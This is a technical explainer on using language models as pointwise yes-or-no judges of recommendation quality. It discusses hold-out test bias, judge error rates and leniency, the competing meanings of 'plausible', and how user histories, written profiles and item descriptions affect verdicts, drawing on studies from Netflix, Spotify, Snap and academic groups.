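# Using a language model as a yes-or-no judge of whether a recommendation fits a user

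## What the judge does and why recommendations are hard to score

A recommender system is software that picks a short list of items for one user from a catalogue too large to browse. Streaming services use such systems to recommend films and podcasts, and shops use them to recommend products. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the system predicts how relevant each item is to the user, ranks the items by that prediction and presents the top of the ranking. The predictions are based mostly on what this user and others have watched, bought or rated.

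A developer who changes the recommendation system needs to know whether the new lists suit users better than the old ones. The developer could ask users, but their answers arrive slowly or not at all. Some developers therefore ask a large language model, a program that is trained on a great deal of text and can follow written instructions. The model receives a description of one user and one recommended item, and it returns yes if the item is a plausible recommendation for that user and no otherwise. In this role, the model is the *judge*, its answer is the *verdict*, and the user and item together are a *pair*.

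### Testing a recommender on hidden choices

The most direct test of a recommender is an A/B test. A company gives the old version to one random group of users and the new version to another, then compares what the groups do. *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment*, a Netflix paper by Ziabari, Chan and colleagues (2026), calls this the gold standard but adds that it is slow and can give some users a worse service while it runs. Companies can't run such a test for every variant their engineers think of. *LLM-based User-Product Relevance Evaluation for Dynamic Product Advertising*, by Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), reports four A/B tests at Snap, which ran over 14-day windows on 10% of the traffic for one kind of advertisement.

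Developers therefore test most variants offline first, on records that already exist. Suppose a user has rated 50 films. The developer hides 10 of the ratings at random, trains the recommender on the other 40 and on other users' training data, and has it list ten films that are not among the 40. If the list includes 3 of the 10 hidden films, the recommender's *recall at 10* for this user is 0.30. The developer averages this score over all users and prefers the recommender with the higher average. A related measure, NDCG, gives more credit for hidden films nearer the top of the list. This is the *hold-out test*, which *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) describes as the standard and most common method in the field.

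### Why unseen items count as failures

Seven films in that list scored no points. The user may have no interest in them, or may never have heard of them and would enjoy every one. The records do not distinguish the two cases, and the hold-out test counts both as failures. Otero (2026), in *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation*, calls this the missing-as-negative assumption. It applies to nearly all possible user-film pairs in MovieLens 32M, a public collection of 32 million film ratings that researchers often use for such tests, because only 0.182% of those pairs have a rating.

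The gaps are not random, which makes them more harmful. Researchers call such feedback *missing not at random*. Users can rate only items they come across, and that depends on what the system showed at the time. *KuaiRec* (2022), which introduced a widely used short-video dataset, names two causes of the distortion: systems show popular items more often, and users more often pick items they already expect to like. A hidden test set drawn from such records has the same bias, so a new recommender that has learned to favour popular items scores well whether or not its lists are good.

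Tian and Ekstrand (2020), in *Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results*, used simulation to measure this error. They generated artificial users whose likes they knew completely, simulated purchases of some of the items each user liked, and ran an ordinary hold-out test on those purchases. One recommender was perfect because it had access to the true likes, and another listed the best-selling items. In nine of the twelve settings, the perfect recommender won at least 86% of the runs on every measure. But in the setting Tian and Ekstrand considered most realistic, which was tuned to video-game purchases on the Steam platform, it won only 5% of the runs by recall, although it won all of them by precision, the share of the list that counts as a hit. The best-seller list had the advantage because the simulated purchases, and so the hidden ones, were concentrated on best-sellers.

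*Extending MovieLens-32M to Provide New Evaluation Objectives* (Smucker and Chamani, 2025) reports a similar result with real users. Fifty-one active users of the MovieLens website each assessed about 670 films that 22 recommenders had proposed to them. The recommender that lists the most-rated films ranked 11th of the 22 in a hold-out test on these users' old ratings, but 19th when scored on their assessments of the proposed films. The participants were much heavier users than average, but that cannot explain the drop, because both rankings come from the same 51 people. Participants judged films they hadn't seen from a poster, a plot summary and a cast list, so those assessments record only whether they expected to enjoy the film. Even with this limitation, collecting the assessments cost about 9,000 Canadian dollars in payments to participants.

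Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, used the same answers to compare many versions of the hold-out test. They ranked 97 configurations of common recommenders by each version and by the participants' stated interest, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and -1 for reversed ones. The best version had a tau of 0.43 with the ranking by stated interest. For lists of ten films in which users were very interested, which is closer to what a website shows, the best tau was 0.29, and no hold-out version ranked the recommender that came first in users' answers higher than 23rd.

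The outcome was worse on KuaiRec, which includes a block of 1,411 users and 3,327 videos in which nearly every user was shown nearly every video. Every hold-out version that Parajuli and colleagues tried gave a negative tau against this block, between -0.17 and -0.59. They did not isolate the reason, but part of it may be that some of their recommenders treated watching time as a rating.

The best-known statistical correction gives a recorded choice more weight the less likely the old system was to show that item. To use it, a developer needs the probability that each item was shown, but Zhang and colleagues note that advertising systems rarely log these probabilities at the stage where candidates are first selected. No weight can help with an item that the old system never showed, as Tian and Ekstrand point out, and such items are often the ones a user would most like to discover.

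### From a user's history to a verdict

A language model can judge whether a film fits a user who has given no feedback on it, by comparing the film's title, genre and plot summary with a description of the user's tastes. Otero keeps existing human ratings and uses the judge only to fill in missing labels. At Snap, Zhang and colleagues use the judge to compare each candidate product with several of the user's past interests. They count the product as relevant if it matches enough of those interests, and use the resulting score to decide which changes to A/B test.

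In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation* (2026), Que, Zhou and colleagues score a recommender by the share of its list that receives a yes, without using hidden choices. They tested this on the nearly complete block of KuaiRec, with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, and counted a video as truly liked if the user had watched it at least twice. For lists of 20 videos, the judge's ranking of recommenders agreed with the true ranking at a tau of 0.71, against 0.29 for the hold-out test. For lists of 50, the figures were 0.43 and 0.29. The comparison included fewer than ten recommenders, so a few swapped places would change these figures considerably. The hold-out test's positive tau also contrasts with the negative values that Parajuli and colleagues obtained from the same collection with a much wider range of recommenders. How badly the hold-out test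 does, and how much a judge improves on it, evidently depends on which recommenders are compared.

In an invented example, a user of a streaming service finished four Nordic crime series over three months, gave up on two sitcoms during the first episode and, most recently, watched a documentary about glaciers. The recommender suggests a six-part Icelandic drama about a geologist who disappears. The developer's program first turns the user's records into text listing titles, genres, dates and how much of each programme the user watched. It then puts this text in a *prompt*, the written input to the model.

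The template that Que and colleagues published begins by assigning the model the role of a strict and impartial judge for a named task. It then sets two rules. The model must infer the user's preferences and give its reasoning before scoring, and it must reject by default, approving an item only on clear evidence. The developer's criteria for a match come next, followed by the required output format (a one-sentence reason and a score of 0 or 1), and finally the user's history and the candidate item.

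For the Icelandic drama, the model might return the reason "The user finishes Nordic crime series and has watched a documentary on glaciers, and the candidate combines the two", with a score of 1. The program records a yes with the reason and goes on to the next pair.

A stored reason can reveal mistakes, such as listing the abandoned sitcoms among the user's favourites, but it is weak evidence that the verdict is right. The same history would also support a no, on the grounds that the user has already watched four series of this kind and has since turned to documentaries. Ziabari and colleagues tested how common this is. They gave a model the viewing histories of Netflix users together with a row of recommended titles, and had it argue once that the user would play something from the row and once that the user would skip it. After they removed every case in which either argument got a fact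 wrong, 960 of 1,246 cases remained. The model could therefore usually give a fluent and accurate reason for either verdict, though the study does not show how often a judge picks the wrong side when left to choose, because the researchers told the model which side to argue.

### One item at a time, or two compared

The judge in the example works *pointwise*, meaning it assesses each item on its own. In *pairwise* judging, the model receives two items, or two whole lists, and chooses the better one. *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fabbri, Penha and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Spotify that does both. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote a profile of each user from 90 days of listening. The same model then used the profile either to decide whether a single episode was a good fit or to compare two lists from different recommenders and name a winner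 or a tie.

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which language models agreed with people more closely when they compared two answers than when they scored answers one by one. But the winner of a pairwise comparison may still be a list made up entirely of poor recommendations, and the developer won't learn this unless the judge is allowed to answer "both bad". Pointwise verdicts, given on one item at a time, can be added up, so a developer can calculate the share of a recommender's items that received a yes and compare it with the share for next month's recommender without judging the old lists again. What follows covers pointwise judging with a yes-or-no answer.

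### Counting the judge's errors

To test a judge, a developer needs some pairs whose right answer is known from another source, either a person's answer or recorded behaviour. That answer is the *reference label*. The developer also has to decide which source to use, because a "yes" can mean different things when it comes from a user, an outside rater or a click log.

An invented set of 200 pairs contains 120 plausible recommendations and 80 implausible ones, according to the reference labels. The judge gives the following verdicts.

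| | Judge answers yes | Judge answers no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly plausible | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Truly implausible | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 132 | 68 | 200 |

The *base rate* is the share of pairs that are truly plausible, 120 out of 200, or 60%. It does not depend on the judge. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly plausible pairs that receive a yes, 108 out of 120, or 0.90. *Specificity* is the share of truly implausible pairs that receive a no, 56 out of 80, or 0.70. This judge therefore rejects 10% of the plausible pairs and accepts 30% of the implausible ones.

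*Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that are right, here (108 + 56) / 200 = 0.82. It is easy to misread because it combines both kinds of error in proportions that depend on the base rate. A program that answered yes to everything would have an accuracy of 0.60 on these pairs, with a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Many studies therefore report a measure of agreement that subtracts the agreement expected by chance.

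The judge answers yes to 132 of the 200 pairs, or 66%, although only 60% are plausible. *Leniency* is this tendency to answer yes more often than the reference labels do. The excess of 6 percentage points comes from 24 wrongful yeses minus 12 wrongful noes, and it changes with the share of plausible pairs, even if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If a worse recommender produced only 40 plausible pairs out of 200, the judge would answer yes to 36 of those and to 48 of the other 160, which makes 42% against a true 20%. If a very good recommender produced 180 plausible pairs, the judge would answer yes to 84% against a true 90%, which is too few rather than too many. A developer who reads the share of yes verdicts as the share of good recommendations will therefore overestimate a weak recommender and underestimate a strong one, unless they correct for the judge's error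 rates.

Published figures on leniency are not directly comparable, because papers divide by different totals. In the Spotify study, Fabbri and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 with 277 ratings of single episodes by 47 listeners. The judge agreed with the listener on 75% of all episodes and approved an episode that the listener did not on another 17%. The figure matching that 17% in the table above is 24 out of 200, or 12%. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) instead gives a false positive rate, the share of truly bad cases that receive a yes, which in the table is 24 out of 80, or 30%. For the newer model GPT-5.4, the paper reports a rate of 0.43, or a specificity of 0.57. That judge assessed suggestions for improving user interfaces, so the number does not carry over to films or podcasts, but it shows that leniency persisted beyond the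 models of 2025.

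## What "plausible" means and whose answer settles it

Suppose the judge answers yes to an Icelandic drama. A stranger who read the user's viewing history might agree. The user might say they aren't interested when asked, then play it anyway and love it. Whether the judge's yes counts as correct depends on which of these responses the developer uses as the reference label.

Recommender researchers often treat these answers as the same. *Recommender Systems* (2023), a primer on the field, counts an item as relevant if the user likes it, enjoys it, is pleased by it or is interested in it. Search researchers make finer distinctions. *Modelling Dynamic Interactions between Relevance Dimensions* (2019) lists several kinds of relevance, including topical relevance (whether a result is about the subject of the query) and situational relevance (how useful the result is). Similar distinctions help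 with recommendations, where a yes can mean at least four things.

### Four meanings and their labels

A yes may mean only that the item matches the tastes in the user's record. This is *taste fit*, and an outside rater can label it by reading the same record and answering for the user. Companies can hire these raters at any time and have them label items the user has never come across. But the raters know no more about the user than the judge does. If something in the record misleads the judge, it will probably mislead them too, and their labels will make the judge's wrong answer look correct.

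*Stated interest* is the user's own answer to a description of the item. Smucker and Chamani collected such answers, and Penha, Petrov and colleagues (2025) used them to test GPT-5 as a judge in *Do LLM-judges Align with Human Relevance in Cranfield-style Recommender Evaluation?* The weakness of this label is that users can say yes without having to try the item. People express interest in long documentaries they never start, and a good plot summary can make a bad film look appealing.

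When the system shows the item, the user may play it, click on it or buy it. This is *choice*, the behaviour that the Netflix researchers had their model generate arguments about. Companies log choices in bulk without asking anyone, but a click also depends on the picture, the position on the page and the items alongside, and a user who did not click may not have noticed the item. *A Task-Centric Perspective on Recommendation Systems* (2025) adds that users reach items for many reasons, such as a deliberate search, so it is an assumption that every interaction shows a preference.

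*Satisfaction* means that the user is glad afterwards. The usual labels are later ratings and repeat use. Otero has the judge assess films that users have already rated, and Que and colleagues counted a video as liked after two viewings. Such labels exist only for items the user chose, and they also reflect things no judge could foresee. For example, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who built the benchmark *ALERT* to test explanations of Amazon recommendations, note that customers' reviews also cover the delivery. Repeat use also misses some satisfied users, since most people watch even an excellent documentary only once.

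If the prompt and the labels define "plausible" differently, some of the judge's correct answers will be counted as errors. For example, if the prompt asks whether an item fits the user's taste but the developer checks the verdicts against clicks, a yes for a suitable item that the user overlooked counts as a false positive. This lowers measured specificity and makes the judge look more lenient than it is.

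### Cases that pull the meanings apart

The following invented cases show how far the four answers can diverge for a single pair.

| Recommended item | Taste fit | Stated interest | Choice | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A washing machine, a month after the user bought one | yes, on a naive reading | no | no | no |
| A toy, after the user bought one for a niece | yes | no | only before a birthday | no |
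| A cartoon, on an account that a parent shares with a child | yes | depends on who answers | yes, by the child | yes, for the child |
| A film the user already knows and loves | yes | perhaps | perhaps | yes |
| A good film unlike anything in the user's history | no | perhaps | perhaps | yes |

A careful rater would reject the washing machine, because people rarely need two. A judge whose prompt mentions only matching interests may well approve it. The developer can fix this by asking the judge whether the user is likely to want the item now.

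Better wording won't help with the toy, because an ordinary purchase record doesn't show that it was a gift. Li and colleagues describe purchases as concrete evidence of what a customer prefers, yet 4% of the purchases in their benchmark come from Amazon's gift-card category, and people buy most gift cards for someone else. Shared accounts cause a deeper problem, because "the user" in the pair is two people. If the parent answers the survey and the child watches, the survey label and the viewing label will contradict each other, although neither is wrong.

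Whether a familiar item is a good recommendation depends on the service. Music listeners often replay favourites, but a film service that lists something the user saw last year wastes a place in its list. A developer has to decide whether familiar items count as good recommendations before anyone labels user-item pairs, and can ask users how well they know each item, as Smucker and Chamani did.

### Raters who answer for someone else

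*Standing in Your Shoes* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) measured how well people can guess another person's taste in films. Sixteen users each rated and reviewed 15 films they had watched. Six recommenders, one of which picked at random, then proposed films, and the users rated these proposals from 1 to 5. Nineteen other people read the users' ratings and reviews and guessed how each user would rate the proposals.

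If ratings of 4 and 5 count as a yes, an outside rater's guess matched the user's own answer on 62% of the pairs. Raters and users each said yes to about half the films, so random guessing would have matched on about 50%. Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, is roughly 0.24. The outside raters agreed with one another more often, on 68% of the pairs. They apparently read the record in a similar way that the user did not always share, although a six-point gap among 16 users is modest evidence for this. Using the majority answer of three raters raised agreement with the user only to 64%, so hiring more raters is a poor substitute for asking the user.

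The outside raters also tended to overestimate how much users would like a film, so leniency is not unique to language models. They erred most on films that users disliked. But when Lu and colleagues ranked the six recommenders by the outside guesses, the ranking agreed with the one from users' own ratings at a tau of about 0.77. A hold-out test on the users' old ratings reached only 0.28. Six recommenders is a small sample, and the one that picks at random should be easy to rank, but the result suggests that many errors about individual films cancel out when averaged.

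Some outside raters barely use the customer's record. Li and colleagues showed crowd workers a customer's purchases, a product and two explanations of why the product suited that customer, one of which was written for a different customer. The majority of nine workers picked the right explanation in 7% of cases, where guessing would have given 50%. Li and colleagues concluded that the workers relied on superficial features of the text. Their two automatic evaluators, one built on Claude 3 Sonnet, did better at 63% and 56%, but that is still close to guessing. The task concerned explanations rather than items, but a developer can check whether raters ignore the history when labeling items by attaching another user's history to some of the pairs and seeing whether the answers change.

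According to *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), developers train and test most language-model judges on the pooled preferences of many people, so the judges imitate a consensus and can miss how one person differs from it. A yes from such a judge may mean that most people would like the item, which is not one of the four meanings above.

### Predicting a welcome surprise

Researchers call a recommendation *serendipitous* when it is relevant and unexpected, though they have no agreed definition. Serendipity is hard for a model to judge because the user's record suggests other items. Kang, Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Exploring the Potential of LLMs for Serendipity Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, compared language models' judgments with real users' answers in two surveys. In one, 11,383 shoppers on the Chinese site Taobao rated on a five-point scale whether a recommended product was a pleasant surprise.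 In the other, 481 MovieLens users gave 2,150 responses about films the site had recommended to them.

Each model received the last ten items in a user's history and rated the recommended item on the same scale. Kang and colleagues also scored the items with four formulas that researchers use when they can't survey users. The best of these, SOG, is a weighted sum, with fixed weights, of an item's relevance, its unpopularity, its difference from the user's history and the variety it brings to a list. The table gives each method's Pearson correlation with users' ratings, which is 0 when two sets of scores have no linear relation and 1 when they have an exact, increasing linear relation.

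| Method | Taobao shoppers | MovieLens users |
|---|---|---|
| SOG formula | 0.046 | 0.057 |
| GPT-4, no examples in the prompt | 0.108 | 0.109 |
| GPT-4, five examples in the prompt | 0.121 | 0.146 |
| Average of three models, with extra data | 0.202 | 0.215 |

The language models beat the formulas, but their best correlation with users' answers is only 0.215, which means the model scores account for less than 5% of the variation in those answers. On Taobao, the best combination was off by an average of 1.3 points on a 1-to-5 scale. Kang and colleagues found these combinations by trying all the options and reporting the best, which tends to overstate the result. The film figure also measures something narrower than serendipity, because they built the users' score from three questions about unexpectedness and left out enjoyment. The 0.202 from Taobao is the better guide because shoppers there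 rated pleasant surprise directly.

On Taobao, the correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.178 when Kang and colleagues told Qwen2.5-14B how curious each shopper was, according to a personality questionnaire. Age, gender and broader personality traits did not help. How a person responds to unfamiliar things seems to matter here, and ten past clicks show little about it.

Tokutake and Okamoto (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Assess Serendipity in Recommender Systems?*, had earlier asked models for a yes-or-no answer, using the same film survey. By their rule, 277 of the 2,150 responses counted as serendipitous, so a program that always answered no would have been right 87% of the time. GPT-4, given only film titles, was right 18% of the time because it said yes to more than nine films in ten. Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is a fairer comparison because it is 0 for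 any judge whose answers don't depend on the truth. The highest J calculated from their results is 0.11, for Llama 2. The survey also asked users whether they were glad they had watched the film, but the rule did not use that answer, so a film could count as serendipitous even if the user regretted watching it.

A follow-up by Tokutake, Okamoto and colleagues (2025), *A Universal Framework for Offline Serendipity Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, had GPT-4o-mini score relevance and unexpectedness before giving a serendipity score from 1 to 5. This worked better than a simple prompt and classified 47% of the films correctly as negative, neutral or positive. However, 62% of the films were negative, so answering "negative" every time would have been more accurate. All three studies used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may reason better about the same ten titles, but they will still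 lack any information the titles don't provide.

### Can taste fit stand in for value?

Most judges assess something close to taste fit, while developers care about how much a recommendation benefits the user. The case for using taste fit as a stand-in for benefit rests on several assumptions, each of which holds in some settings but not others.

The argument assumes that the record reflects the user's own tastes. Gifts and shared accounts weaken that assumption, as does the old recommender's influence on what the user saw. One gift among 200 purchases hardly matters, but a new customer's record may consist of three purchases, two of them gifts.

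Using a language model as a judge also assumes that the text about an item contains what the user responds to. Two films can share a genre, a star and a premise but differ in quality. Lu and colleagues asked their outside raters which attributes of each film, such as its director or actors, the user would like. The users agreed with 46% of the attributes the raters picked, compared with 21% of those picked at random. A language model has an advantage over these raters with famous films, since its training data probably included reviews of them, but not with new and obscure items, for which other evidence is also scarcest.

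The premise that people want more of what they liked before should be limited to things they consume repeatedly, since someone who has just bought a washing machine rarely wants another. In support of this limit, Kang and colleagues found that telling the model how similar an item was to the user's history improved its ratings for films but made little difference for Taobao products.

Finally, an item that fits has to bring the user some value. *Recommender Systems* describes relevance, in a broad sense that includes enjoyment, as necessary for value, but relevance doesn't guarantee it. A narrower fit with the user's taste isn't necessary, since a welcome surprise has value without it.

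Aouali, Vasile and colleagues (2026), in *RecoAtlas*, tested how closely a judge's scores follow customers' behaviour. They collected small sets of musical products, each set reviewed favourably by a single Amazon customer within a week, and had GPT-5.6 write a shopping request that each set would satisfy. A shopping agent then answered 1,960 such requests, once with search tools that matched text and once with tools trained on customers' behaviour. With the behavioural tools, the agent found 11.6% of the customers' actual products, compared with 8.1% with the text-matching tools. GPT-5.6, acting as judge, scored the relevance of the two groups of recommendations at 0.864 and 0.872 out of 1, a difference that could be due to chance.

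The judge may have missed a real improvement, or it may have been right that both sets were equally suitable. A customer who bought one guitar tuner might have been just as happy with another, but the behavioural measure counts only the one they bought. The experiment can't show which explanation is correct. Scores this close to the maximum also make it hard to detect a better recommender. The judge in this test compared products with a written request rather than a user's history, which should have made its task easier.

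Taste fit is most defensible for comparing recommenders of films, music or podcasts on users with long histories. It can also help screen out bad recommendations. The Spotify judges that Fabbri and colleagues tested caught 66% of the episodes that clearly clashed with a listener's preferences. Taste fit needs support from users' own labels when it is used to estimate how many users will be glad of their recommendations.

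### One good item and ten good items

Even a perfect judge of single items can give a poor list full marks. Suppose a recommender offers the viewer of Nordic crime ten more Nordic crime series. Each one fits, so the share of yes verdicts is 100%. Another recommender offers five of these series, three documentaries about the Arctic and two comedies. The judge rejects only the comedies, so this list scores 80%, but many viewers would prefer it.

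*Users and Assessors in the Context of INEX*, a paper on evaluating search engines, distinguishes relevance that depends on what the user has already inspected from relevance that does not. Pointwise verdicts capture only the second kind. The tenth crime series in a list of recommendations gets the same yes as the first, although it adds much less to the list.

In shopping, the items in a list may also need to work together. Aouali and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to learn guitar and needs a guitar, a tuner, picks and a strap, not several guitars. Showing the judge the whole list does not ensure that it checks for this. Their judge read each set as a whole, but its instructions reserved the top score for sets in which every product met a need in the request, and several near-identical guitars could meet that condition.

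A developer can handle near-duplicate products separately. Aouali and colleagues gave their agent a tool that flags a product if it is in the same subcategory as an earlier one and their descriptions are almost identical on a numerical similarity measure. If the developer applied such a rule before counting the yes verdicts, a group of near-copies would get credit only once. How much variety to reward beyond that depends on what the user is doing. Someone about to buy a first guitar may want to compare five similar ones, but may not want to see any a week later, after buying one.

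## What the judge is shown about the user and the item

A verdict depends on the text in the prompt and on what the model learned in training. To get a verdict on the Icelandic drama, the developer's program has to choose some of the user's past viewing, write it as text, perhaps add the time of day, and describe the drama. Each step discards information, and each kind of loss leads to a different kind of wrong verdict.

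### From a log to a text

The simplest rule is to keep the latest events. At Netflix, Ziabari and colleagues listed each user's viewing in chronological order and cut the list to a fixed number of events, 50 in most of their experiments. At Spotify, Fabbri and colleagues used the shows and episodes that the listener had engaged with most over the previous 90 days. Both rules favour current interests. Someone who listens to history podcasts every winter may seem in July to have no interest in history, so the judge will tend to reject a good history episode. Selecting by engagement also leaves out what the user tried and abandoned. If the program kept only what the user finished, the two abandoned sitcoms would disappear from the prompt, and the judge would have no evidence there against recommending a third.

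A longer record also reflects the user's older tastes, which can conflict with recent ones. In one of the Netflix cases, the user skipped a row of romantic comedies. A model produced arguments for both outcomes: the user would play the row because their latest viewing was light-hearted, or skip it because they had long preferred intense drama.

Penha and colleagues had no dates for the film ratings they gave to GPT-5, so they drew up to 1,000 films at random from each user's history. This keeps old and new tastes in proportion, but the judge can't tell whether a favourite dates from twenty years ago or last month. The size of a history also limits how much of it the judge can be shown. Participants had rated 1,425 films on average, and a full history with descriptions came to about 170,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), with the longest reaching a million. At the other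 extreme, the clothing judge that Que and colleagues tested stopped being useful with only one or two past items as input.

The program then writes a line of text for each event, recording what the user did but not why. Fabbri and colleagues point out that stopping a podcast after ten minutes can mean dislike, mild curiosity or a distraction. A judge that treats every early stop as dislike will wrongly reject similar items.

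The judge also doesn't see other users' records. A recommender trained on behaviour may have learned that people who finish Nordic crime series often enjoy a certain cookery show, even though the two descriptions have nothing in common. Penha and colleagues caution that language models may know little about such patterns. The judge may therefore undervalue a recommender that is good at finding them. Some records can't be turned into useful text at all. Que and colleagues excluded a public music dataset, Yahoo!R3, because it identifies its items only by number.

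### Replacing the history with a written profile

A developer can have a language model summarise the events and give the judge that summary instead. In the Spotify system, GPT-4.1 received episode titles, descriptions, transcripts and topic tags, along with how much of each episode the user had heard. It wrote a profile under six headings: listening habits, depth of engagement, preferred format, breadth or specialisation, curiosity across fields, and main interests. An example in the paper includes the line "Finishes space-tech episodes, partial for tech news analysis." The judge then received the user's profile and the candidate episode's description.

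A profile is much shorter than a history, and the developer can reuse it for every item recommended to that user. It can also state a pattern that would otherwise be spread over hundreds of lines of history. *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation* (2025) notes that users can inspect and edit such a profile, unlike the lists of numbers that many recommenders use to represent them, but that nobody knows how far users recognise themselves in these profiles.

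The same compression also creates risks. A profile goes stale unless someone rewrites it, and it can be so generic that it fits almost anyone. Otero had Llama 4 Scout write profiles from film ratings, and the published example describes a user with "a diverse range of movie preferences" who likes action, adventure, science fiction and drama and dislikes films that lack depth. The profile's instructions for the judge list *The Last Temptation of Christ* as an example of poor storytelling or acting. The user may well have rated that film low, but a rating doesn't include a reason, and the model apparently supplied one.

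An error in a user's profile affects every later verdict on that user. If the judge assesses 100 films with the same faulty profile, all 100 verdicts can be biased in the same direction, and judging another 100 films won't average the error out. Adding users helps, as long as their profiles don't share the fault.

Otero compared the written profile with the raw list of rated films for 500 MovieLens users, and repeated the test on a collection of book ratings. The judge predicted ratings that the users had already given, on a scale up to 5. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and actual ratings when the prompt contained no plot summaries.

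| What the judge received about the user | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Written profile | 1.11 | 1.31 |
| Raw history with ratings | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Both | 0.91 | 1.04 |

The raw history gave clearly better predictions than the profile, and adding the profile to the history made them worse. This may be partly because a list of ratings shows how readily a user gives high marks, which a description of tastes does not. That information matters more for predicting an exact rating than for a yes-or-no judgment. However, the popular titles in a raw history may bias the judge towards other popular titles.

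### The Spotify comparison

Fabbri and colleagues made the most direct comparison of profile and history for yes-or-no verdicts. Each of the 47 participants received podcast recommendations from two unnamed recommenders, usually three episodes from each. One relied mainly on the episodes' content and the other mainly on other listeners' behaviour. Participants rated how well each episode matched their interests on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and said which recommender suited them better. Their 277 ratings covered 227 different episodes.

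GPT-4.1 judged the same episodes twice, once from the written profile and once from the full set of shows and episodes in the listening history. The third method, a baseline with no judge, compared each episode's description with the profile using Sentence-BERT, a program that turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. An episode counted as a match if its description's list was close enough to the profile's.

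The main measure was *ROC-AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the method scores a randomly chosen episode that a listener approved higher than a randomly chosen one that a listener did not, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If a judge answers only yes or no, ROC-AUC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, so the judge in the invented set of 200 pairs, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, would have a ROC-AUC of 0.80.

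| Method | ROC-AUC on single episodes | Agreement with listener on the better recommender | Share of clear mismatches caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with written profile | 0.644 | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 with raw history | 0.648 | 62% | 67% |
| Text similarity to profile | 0.487 | 51% | 50% |

The 0.004 performance gap between the profile and the raw history on single episodes is far too small to mean anything with 277 pairs. The profile's lead in choosing the better recommender amounts to two of the 47 participants. The study therefore supports using a profile to save space, but it doesn't show that a profile improves verdicts. Text similarity did no better than guessing, which suggests that GPT-4.1 was doing more than matching topics.

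As reported earlier, the judge that saw the profile agreed with the listener 75% of the time and wrongly said yes 17% of the time, so it wrongly said no about 8% of the time. These figures look better than the ROC-AUC of 0.644, probably because of the base rate, which is the share of episodes that listeners approved. If the ROC-AUC was calculated from the yes-or-no verdicts, the figures are consistent only with a base rate of about 72% or about 16%. A program that always gave the more common answer would then have been right 72% or 84% of the time, so the 75% agreement is weak evidence of skill. On the same assumption, Youden's J is 0.29.

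In a separate analysis, Fabbri and colleagues varied how many episodes went into the profile. Accuracy rose from 0.51 with 5 episodes to 0.59 with 20, which suggests that a profile built from only a few episodes is a poor basis for judging. The paper does not explain the gap between the 0.59 and the 75% match. Counting neutral ratings differently could produce it, but that is a guess.

Participants also reviewed their own profiles. Most found them a reasonable broad summary but were more divided on whether they captured deeper interests. Some said the profiles left out their favourite hosts or the tone they like. Others found the topics too narrow and shaped by what they had heard lately, and several said the short window of listening history didn't reflect their lasting tastes.

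### The moment and the item

A history describes the user in general but not the moment when a recommendation arrives, so the Netflix prompt also included *session context*, such as the current time and the device. Ziabari and colleagues found this to be among the most critical inputs, although they give no separate figure for its effect. Their reference label was the user's choice, which depends heavily on the moment. Without session context, a judge may approve a three-hour film for someone who opened the app on a phone during a lunch break.

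A developer scoring recommendations that no user has received yet has no real session to describe in the prompt. The developer can describe a typical session, but the verdict then applies only to similar sessions. Alternatively, the developer can leave out the session and ask only whether the item fits the user's tastes.

The item's description usually consists of a title, a genre, a summary and the people involved, often without pictures or sound. Spotify's participants saw each episode's cover and could play part of the audio, while the judge received only text. The participants said afterwards that the host, the tone and their familiarity with the show had influenced their ratings. A judge that has only a summary will tend to approve an episode on the right subject even if the listener dislikes the presenter's voice. This may explain some of the 17% of wrong yeses, but nobody repeated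 the test with audio, so we don't know how much.

In the film study by Penha and colleagues, participants saw the film's poster, but the judge, GPT-5, did not. GPT-5 was given the film's average rating and number of ratings, which participants did not see. When the judge and the user see different descriptions of an item, some of their disagreement comes from that difference rather than from how the judge reads the user's taste.

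Poor text causes other errors. Que and colleagues had three people check the reasons their judge gave on KuaiRec, whose video descriptions are noisier than those in their clothing data. The cited evidence was in the user's record for 88% of approvals but only 75% of rejections, compared with 81% and 85% for clothing. Adding more text doesn't always help. GPT-5 agreed with users slightly more often when most kinds of film detail were added to the title. In Otero's test, however, plot summaries increased the average error from 0.62 to 0.81 when the judge had the raw history, though they reduced it from 1.11 to 1.03 when it had the written profile.

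### Answers that leak into the history

A developer who checks the judge's verdicts against recorded behaviour must keep that behaviour out of the prompt. Suppose the reference label is that the user played an Icelandic drama on 10 April. The history shown to the judge must end before that date. If it runs until June, it may include the drama itself or its second season, and the judge will answer yes based on evidence that didn't exist when the recommendation was made. Its measured sensitivity will then be higher than it can achieve on new recommendations. The leak is harder to notice in a written profile, because a phrase such as "enjoys Icelandic drama" has no date.

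Ziabari and colleagues avoided this by ending each history when the row appeared on the user's screen. Otero built the history from 80% of each user's ratings and tested on the other 20%, which keeps the tested films out of the prompt. But unless the ratings are split by date, the history can include ratings the user made after the tested one.

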